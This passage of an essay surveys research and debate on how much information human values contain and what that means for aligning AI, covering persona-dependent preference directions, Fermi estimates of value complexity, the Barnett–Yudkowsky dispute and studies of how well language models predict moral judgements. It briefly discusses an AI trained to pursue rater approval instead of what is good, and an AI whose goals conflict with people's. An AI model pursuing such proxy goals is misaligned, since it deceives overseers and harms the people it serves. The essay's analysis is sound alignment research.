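*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) bears directly on the elephant objection. The researchers offered language models many pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose, and calculated from these choices how strongly it preferred each of several thousand tasks. They then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted these preferences. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the model's actual preferences. The direction also controlled the model's choices. When the researchers pushed the activity for one task up along the direction and the activity for the other task down, the model chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time. It chose that task about 1 per cent of the time when they reversed the push.

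These results all came from the model in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The team then told it to play other characters, including an evil one whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the direction contained the assistant's values, its predictions should have correlated with the evil character's preferences no better than that, but the correlation was +0.24. The model's activity was further along the direction for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when it played the assistant, and the reverse when it played the evil character. Pushing the model's activity along the direction made the evil character more evil.

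So the direction means something like "good, by the standards of whoever I am playing". One direction can work for two characters who want opposite things, which means it can't contain either character's standards. The characters share the direction only partly, because a direction found with one character remains somewhat biased towards that character's preferences. But Gilg and colleagues found some transfer between every pair of the seven characters they compared.

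*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar direction in another model, which tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. For example, it distinguishes correct code from corrupted code, and pushing the model towards the high end makes it less likely to correct itself. The model's position on this axis shows its estimate of how well things are going, but not what it is trying to do.

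### A short program behind the values

There is a better argument for the post's general idea than the bound or the experiments on language models. If a few factors describe most of the differences between people's values, that might be a sign that human values have a simple source. Suppose that every baby's brain contains a short program that rewards things like sweetness, warmth, company and approval, and that adult values develop from these rewards through a general ability to learn. The program is the same in everyone except for the strength of each reward, which varies with a person's genes. Adults would then differ mainly in those few strengths, and a psychologist would find few factors because the source was simple.

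The genome gives some independent support. A commenter on *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* summarised the argument that, because the genome is small, the unlearned part of what generates human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of things like a fuzzy face detector. In Buller's example, infants like to look at three blobs, which suggests what such a detector might respond to. The commenter asked whether this contradicts the complexity of value, and the reply was that answering would take at least one essay.

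However, a small number of factors is weak evidence that the program is short. A long program might also have only a few settings that vary between people, because evolution would tend to remove variation from the rest. The post notes that Byrnes has in mind thousands of lines of pseudocode, which is far more than ten adjustable strengths. A reward for company may be one channel with one strength, but much of the program could be instructions for recognising company. The post concedes that getting the structure of the bottleneck wrong "can still kill us".

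The commenter who brought up elephants also objected that a short reward program doesn't limit the values that people learn with it. For example, language models are scored during their initial training only on how well they predict the next piece of text. That rule fits on one line, but what the models learn from the text fills billions of parameters. A baby has the same innate equipment for language whether it grows up with Finnish or Japanese, so the equipment can't contain the vocabulary of either. If people learn values in a similar way, the same reward for approval could lead one child to care about family honour and another about scientific rigour.

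In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, one way to produce somebody's values is to run the reward program and the learning process on everything that has happened to that person. This gives

K(values) ≤ K(reward program) + K(learning process) + K(experience) + a constant

The experience term covers years of sights, conversations and accidents, so it could be enormous, and in that case a short reward program does little to lower the limit. Values could still be simple, because a person may learn something quite simple from a great deal of experience. The same commenter thought that brains, like any effective learner, must favour simple solutions, and that values would therefore tend somewhat towards simplicity even without a genetic bottleneck. The commenter guessed that values are not particularly simple, but small enough to leave the brain room for other things.

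The picture changes if the experience comes free:

K(values | experience) ≤ K(reward program) + K(learning process) + a constant

The amount an AI still has to learn about human values can be small if the innate machinery behind them is simple. An AI that has read much of what people have written already has a good deal of second-hand human experience, and may have many of the relevant concepts. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay that draws on Byrnes, proposes that human values are mostly concepts that people learn through language and that the brain then links to simple rewards. By its own account, the essay is almost certainly wrong in many respects, but if it is right about this, a well-read AI may mainly lack the links between those concepts and the rewards.

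That is the strongest argument for the post's optimism, and it doesn't require values to have few dimensions. But somebody would still have to find out what the innate rewards are, or find another way to get an AI to care about the right concepts once it has them. Reading might also not supply the rest of the experience, since people learn part of what they value by being hungry, ill or in love.

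A third commenter suggested decision theory, the theory of rational choice, as a different simple source. If ethics recommended nearly the same actions as some version of decision theory, an alien could learn human ethics by learning that version and a community's particular tastes. Curry and colleagues make a similar proposal, that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. A description of human ethics would still have to include the community's tastes, which might make up most of it.

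The post argues that even if evolution gave people a bottleneck, an AI probably won't have one, because engineers design AI systems and no comparable pressure forces the systems' motives through a few channels. It therefore warns that an AI's values may be harder to infer than a person's, and that an AI with a bottleneck of its own might still generalise in ways that people would not accept.

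## Estimates of how much information human values contain

None of these arguments about reward programs and principal components measures in bits how much people share. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made such an estimate for knowledge of a language, which people also have in common. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, they calculated that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, of information about the language.

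### What English speakers know

They made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from simple assumptions that aims only at the right order of magnitude. For each part of the language, they estimated how uncertain a learner is at the start, measured by Shannon's entropy, and subtracted the uncertainty that remains at the end. A child who starts with eight equally likely possibilities and becomes certain of one has learned 3 bits. The table gives their results in bits.

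| Part of the language | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| How words sound | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| What words mean | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Grammar takes surprisingly little information. Mollica and Piantadosi used 111 textbook sentences that illustrate different English constructions, and counted the ways of grouping the words of each sentence into a branching tree. A sentence of 11 words has 16,796 possible trees, so it takes 14 bits to pick the right one. All 111 sentences together take 697 bits. Speech sounds add about 750 bits, at 15 bits for each of 50 sounds.

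Nearly everything else in the estimate depends on the size of the vocabulary, which Mollica and Piantadosi put at 40,000 words and idioms. They allowed 10 bits for each word's sound, since English sound sequences are fairly predictable, and 2 bits for its frequency. The 2 bits came from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more frequent. Participants were right 76.6 per cent of the time, which Mollica and Piantadosi took to mean that people sort words into about four frequency classes.

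Meanings account for 96 per cent of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space with N dimensions, and took the information in it to be

(N/2) · log₂(R/r)

Here R is the spread of all possible meanings, and r is the much smaller spread of things that a known word could refer to. Distances between 10,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of related words, suggested about one bit per dimension. Earlier research suggested 300 dimensions, so each word takes 300 bits, and 40,000 words take 12 million. (The paper defines R and r as standard deviations, in which case the formula should not divide by two. Correcting this would raise the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, still below the upper bound.)

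Psychologists usually describe how speakers differ in verbal ability with one score or a few. A score recorded to 8 bits is a useful summary of how somebody compares with other speakers, but it doesn't include the words of English or which of them the person knows. If English had 80,000 words, marking the ones that somebody knows would take at most 80,000 bits, which is less than 1 per cent of the total.

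Language is therefore like the genome, in that a few scores can describe how people differ even though people share a large amount of content. This is not evidence that shared values contain as much information as shared language. Speakers have to agree on thousands of words to understand one another, and a child who calls cats "dogs" is soon corrected, but people can live together without agreeing on values in that much detail.

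The estimate gives a rough idea of how much prior knowledge Schwartz's survey relies on. At 300 bits each, the meanings of its 57 values would take 17,100 bits, about 95 times the 180 bits that a completed questionnaire can hold. Even those 17,100 bits would only locate each value among other meanings.

For their lower bound on meanings, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! ways to match them, and log₂(40,000!) is 553,809 bits, or about 14 bits per word. That is about a twentieth of the 300 bits per word estimated when children also have to learn the concepts.

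### Estimates for values

In a LessWrong post, *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, Roger Dearnaley similarly estimated that human values contain 10⁸ to 10¹² bytes of information, or 100 megabytes to a terabyte. The range is wide because Dearnaley's comparisons measure different things.

Dearnaley estimates an upper bound of around 10 gigabytes, assuming unlimited computing power. In principle, a computer could use this much data to simulate whole societies, given the genomes of humans and enough crop species to feed them, some biochemistry, and facts about the Earth such as its climate. Researchers could then study the simulated people to learn everything about human values, if they were willing to ignore the suffering this might cause. The human genome takes up 750 megabytes of the total, at two bits for each of its three billion letters. The bound may be ten or a hundred times too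 high, because much of the DNA probably does nothing or only regulates the body's chemistry.

In an earlier online discussion, one commenter put the compressed human genome at about 70 megabytes and offered this as a first estimate of the size of human values. Ordinary compression doesn't shorten DNA nearly that much, so the figure makes sense only if most of the genome can be left out. Another commenter objected that one would also have to specify people's early environment and exact place in history. The first replied that an AI would live in the same world as people, so nobody would need to write the environment down.

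That reply is reasonable for an AI that can observe humans, but it changes the question from how much information human values contain to how much more information such an observer needs. The objection is right for a description that must be complete on its own, because the genome doesn't contain the experience from which people learn. Dearnaley accepts a similar limit and applies the genome bound only to values that don't depend on history or social context.

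Since nobody could run such a simulation, Dearnaley also estimates how much information an AI somewhat more capable than people would need in a form it could read. The high estimate is a hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology. These 10,000 books would take up about 100 gigabytes, or a terabyte with plenty of illustrations.

The low estimates are based on how much zookeepers and parents need to know. Zookeepers can keep most species alive, and even breed them, without simulating their cells. Dearnaley guesses that a capable AI could do the same for one species after reading ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, which would take 100 megabytes to a gigabyte. Humans kept this way would not have a great life, but it would be much better than extinction, and they could tell the AI what was wrong with their enclosure.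 A handful of good books, or about 10 megabytes, can make a noticeable difference to how well parents raise children, so Dearnaley guesses that everything parents need to know comes to about 100 megabytes.

| Basis of the estimate | Size | What it would provide | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed human genome | 70 MB | Instructions for growing a person | A womb, an upbringing, history |
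| Genomes of people and crops | 10 GB | A simulation of societies | Unlimited computing power |
| 10,000 textbooks | 100 GB to 1 TB | Expert knowledge of how not to harm people | A reader that understands them |
| Zookeeping | 100 MB to 1 GB | Survival in tolerable conditions | A capable keeper |
| Parenting | 100 MB | A reasonably good childhood | A human parent, or a substitute |

All of these figures are estimates, because nobody has written a description of human values, tested whether it was complete, and counted its bits. Dearnaley calls the exercise an initial Fermi estimate and asks other people for their own estimates.

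Most of the information in the books isn't about values. A veterinary textbook explains which drug cures an infection, but the animal only wants to stop feeling ill. Mollica and Piantadosi cite an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person's total memory holds on the order of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. If that is roughly right, Dearnaley's terabyte is about 8,000 times what one person can remember. Even the 100 megabytes for parenting would take up most of a parent's memory, although printed text can be compressed several times over.

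Dearnaley's range covers the information that developers would have to supply at the start for an AI to be close enough to human values to improve its understanding without killing or silencing anyone along the way. Despite the post's title, it does not cover everything that people value. Dearnaley writes that a complete model in any usable format "might be truly vast".

### Do the details all matter?

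The amount of that starting information matters less if an AI can safely get some of it wrong. Yudkowsky's comparison with a telephone number suggests that a single wrong digit would spoil the result. Dearnaley replies that a single error doesn't usually spoil other kinds of practical knowledge. A doctor who believes that strychnine cures colds is dangerous, but most errors in a medical textbook would do limited harm. Even an aircraft, where many failures are fatal, can fly safely with a broken reading light.

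In Dearnaley's thought experiment, humans find a planet whose intelligent inhabitants have died out and decide to raise a new generation of them. The humans have the aliens' books, videos and internet, and a language model trained on them. Dearnaley thinks the humans would probably soon do better than abusive alien parents, even without getting 99.99 per cent of alien parenting right, partly because the children could complain.

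This account is plausible for a cautious carer who listens, but less convincing for a powerful AI that searches for the outcome its model rates highest, because such a search will tend to find outcomes the model gets wrong. Dearnaley acknowledges this by assuming that the AI is prudent and doesn't push society far beyond familiar conditions before it understands people well, though how an AI would acquire that prudence is a separate problem.

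### Pointing to values a model already knows

The parenting estimate also assumes that an AI with only 100 megabytes of advice has something to replace a human parent's ability to imagine how a child feels. Dearnaley gives it a language model that it can ask how people would react. The language model contains a great deal of information about human values, but Dearnaley leaves out its size because developers will build it anyway. The 100 megabytes are therefore a conditional complexity, the length of a description when other information is already available.

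This quantity matters more to anyone who builds an AI from a model trained on human text. One reader of Dearnaley's post said that specifying human values takes much less information given a snapshot of the internet. Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound shows how large the reduction can be. Picking one concept out of 40,000 takes log₂(40,000), or about 15 bits, however much information the concept contains. If a model already has a concept of what people would consider good, the remaining task may be to point to it.

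In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) explains why pointing to human values might work where a full description would fail. When people choose what to buy, they weigh price, safety, beauty, reliability and many other criteria, most of them implicit. They couldn't list them all, let alone say whether sustainability matters one and a half times as much as safety or three times as much, so nobody can program such values into a machine explicitly. But Heylighen holds that language models still absorb these values, because they learn from text written by people who had them.

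### Barnett and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute about this began with Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, should make three people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic about alignment: Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

Much of the dispute concerns a parable in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a machine that brings about any outcome you specify. You ask it to move her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes a whole human morality, and adds that "just because this complexity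 is finite does not make it small".

Barnett separates three things an AI might do with human values. It might understand them, which MIRI had always expected of an advanced AI. It might give developers a function they can use to evaluate any outcome. Or it might care about human values and act on them. Barnett claims that MIRI had considered the second hard as well as the third, largely because human values are complex. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

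GPT-4 seemed to make the second task much easier. It usually gave a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and developers could read and use that answer. Barnett expected later models to judge outcomes about as reliably as ordinary people. He argued that nobody should demand more, since the values in the parable are those of the person making the wish. If so, the complexity of value means only that an AI has to learn human values instead of having a programmer write them down.

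Yudkowsky replied in the comments that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He considers it straightforward in theory to give an AI accurate beliefs, but hard to shape what it wants. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences. He wrote that having it in the AI's predictions helps only in the way that smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. In 2024 he added a note to the parable saying that it was about what an AI has to want.

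This answers a claim that Barnett had explicitly not made, as Barnett pointed out. But it also contains an answer to the claim Barnett did make. A commenter summarised Barnett's position as saying that a very short program now points to human values, namely calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a very short program, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. A third objected that the stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while developers could build a language model into the AI.

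The telephone example shows that a description can be short without being useful. The program has to be connected to what the AI pursues, and knowing its length does not help developers do that. But the objection is also a good one, because a source of moral judgement that is fast, well informed and part of the system gives developers new options. For example, they can use its judgements as feedback when they train another AI.

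Even a short pointer would not make training likely to produce the right goal. One commenter argued that when a model contains more information about the world, every goal becomes easier to point to, including the wrong ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training produces that goal. If "do what is good" takes 10 bits more than "do what the raters will approve of", training is about 1,000 times less likely to produce it. The ratio is the same whether the two descriptions take 30 and 20 bits or 20,010 and 20,000. On this view, the amount of information in human values matters less than how it compares with the amount in other goals that fit the same training data.

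Barnett's argument about timing is stronger. MIRI's writers had expected machines to understand ordinary language only shortly before they became dangerously capable, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early. He and his colleagues still asked how anyone would use those abilities to make alignment easier. One suggestion was to make AI systems reason in text so that people could read that reasoning.

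Someone else in the thread, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a sensible plan would aim for traits such as accepting correction and having few side effects on the world, rather than put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He argued that training data lacks these traits because ordinary people do not hold them as values. Somebody answered that people do write about them, so the data also contains the concepts.

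A year later, Barnett regretted the post's wording but not its argument, which he restated in terms of behaviour. He argued that language models usually do what their users mean, rather than taking instructions disastrously literally as the machine in the parable does. The disagreement continues in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics who predict disaster offer no standard argument to respond to.

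### How well do models predict moral judgements?

Newer evidence supports Barnett's claim that models have learned a great deal about what people approve of. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, and each situation received about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5's estimates explained 91 per cent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than the ratings of 97.8 per cent of participants.

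The comparison with people favors the models because they had to predict the average, while people gave their own opinions. Some errors were also large. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7 for reading in church, when the average was 6.4, and 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, when the average was 7.7. The newer models tended to make similar errors.

A test of this size also can't show how much information about human values the models contain. If the estimates and averages follow bell curves, explaining 91 per cent of the variation means that each estimate removes about ½ · log₂(1/0.09), or 1.7 bits, of uncertainty. Together, the 555 estimates therefore confirm fewer than 1,000 bits of shared content. The instructions to the model were about 1,000 characters long, nearly as many as the 1,110 digits needed to list the 555 averages to one decimal place. The instructions save space because they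 can be reused for a million other situations, but most of those remain untested.

Correlations are even higher for starkly moral or immoral acts. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used 17 acts, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. Correlations between people's moral ratings and those of three openly available models ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

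But some models confused moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Its estimates of objects' prices correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act mentioned beside them, and at only 0.24 with the actual prices. Morality affected the grammar ratings of most openly available models, across sizes from 4 to 72 billion parameters. It did not affect those of the closed models, although at least two of them, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, still confused morality with price. This matters for pointing to values because a pointer to "good" in such a model may pick out a mixture of things that people keep separate.

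A model's moral ratings can also correlate highly with people's without reflecting what makes an act right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.9 and "to shave him" at 0.5. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.9 and −3.8. Across the four models tested, correlations with people's ratings were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 for the changed ones.

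People may have missed some changes too, since they gave a positive rating, 1.8, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection". More importantly, all four models are now old, and none was among the best even when Schröder and colleagues published. The study is therefore better evidence about the test than about current models. It shows that a test with familiar scenarios can greatly overstate a model's grasp of morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a similar weakness in earlier research, where relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

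Larger models seem to match people better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The distance from people's preferences was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large would be about a fifth closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained only half of the variation between models, so training methods and other differences probably matter too.

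Most of these studies compare models with averages across people, often Americans. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) used surveys from many countries, and none of the models it tested matched local moral attitudes well in every country.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) asked people and five models about someone who reported wrongdoing internally, to an outside body or to the public, or who did not report it. The models' moral judgements resembled people's, but they attributed different motives to the person. A model that agrees with people about familiar cases for different reasons may disagree with them about a new one.

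The evidence on prediction therefore makes it more credible that models already capture much of the content of human values, though less reliably than the best correlations suggest. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to predict people well. To test his view, researchers would have to find out what a capable AI pursues when its own goals conflict with people's.

Neither Barnett's argument nor Yudkowsky's relies on how many factors psychologists find in surveys. Barnett's depends on models reproducing people's judgements, and studies like Strimling's measure this against average ratings, which factor analysis subtracts before looking for factors. Yudkowsky's depends only partly on how much an AI would have to want in total. Soares has long said that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all. If so, it would be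 hard to make an AI pursue even a goal with one dimension and a one-line definition.
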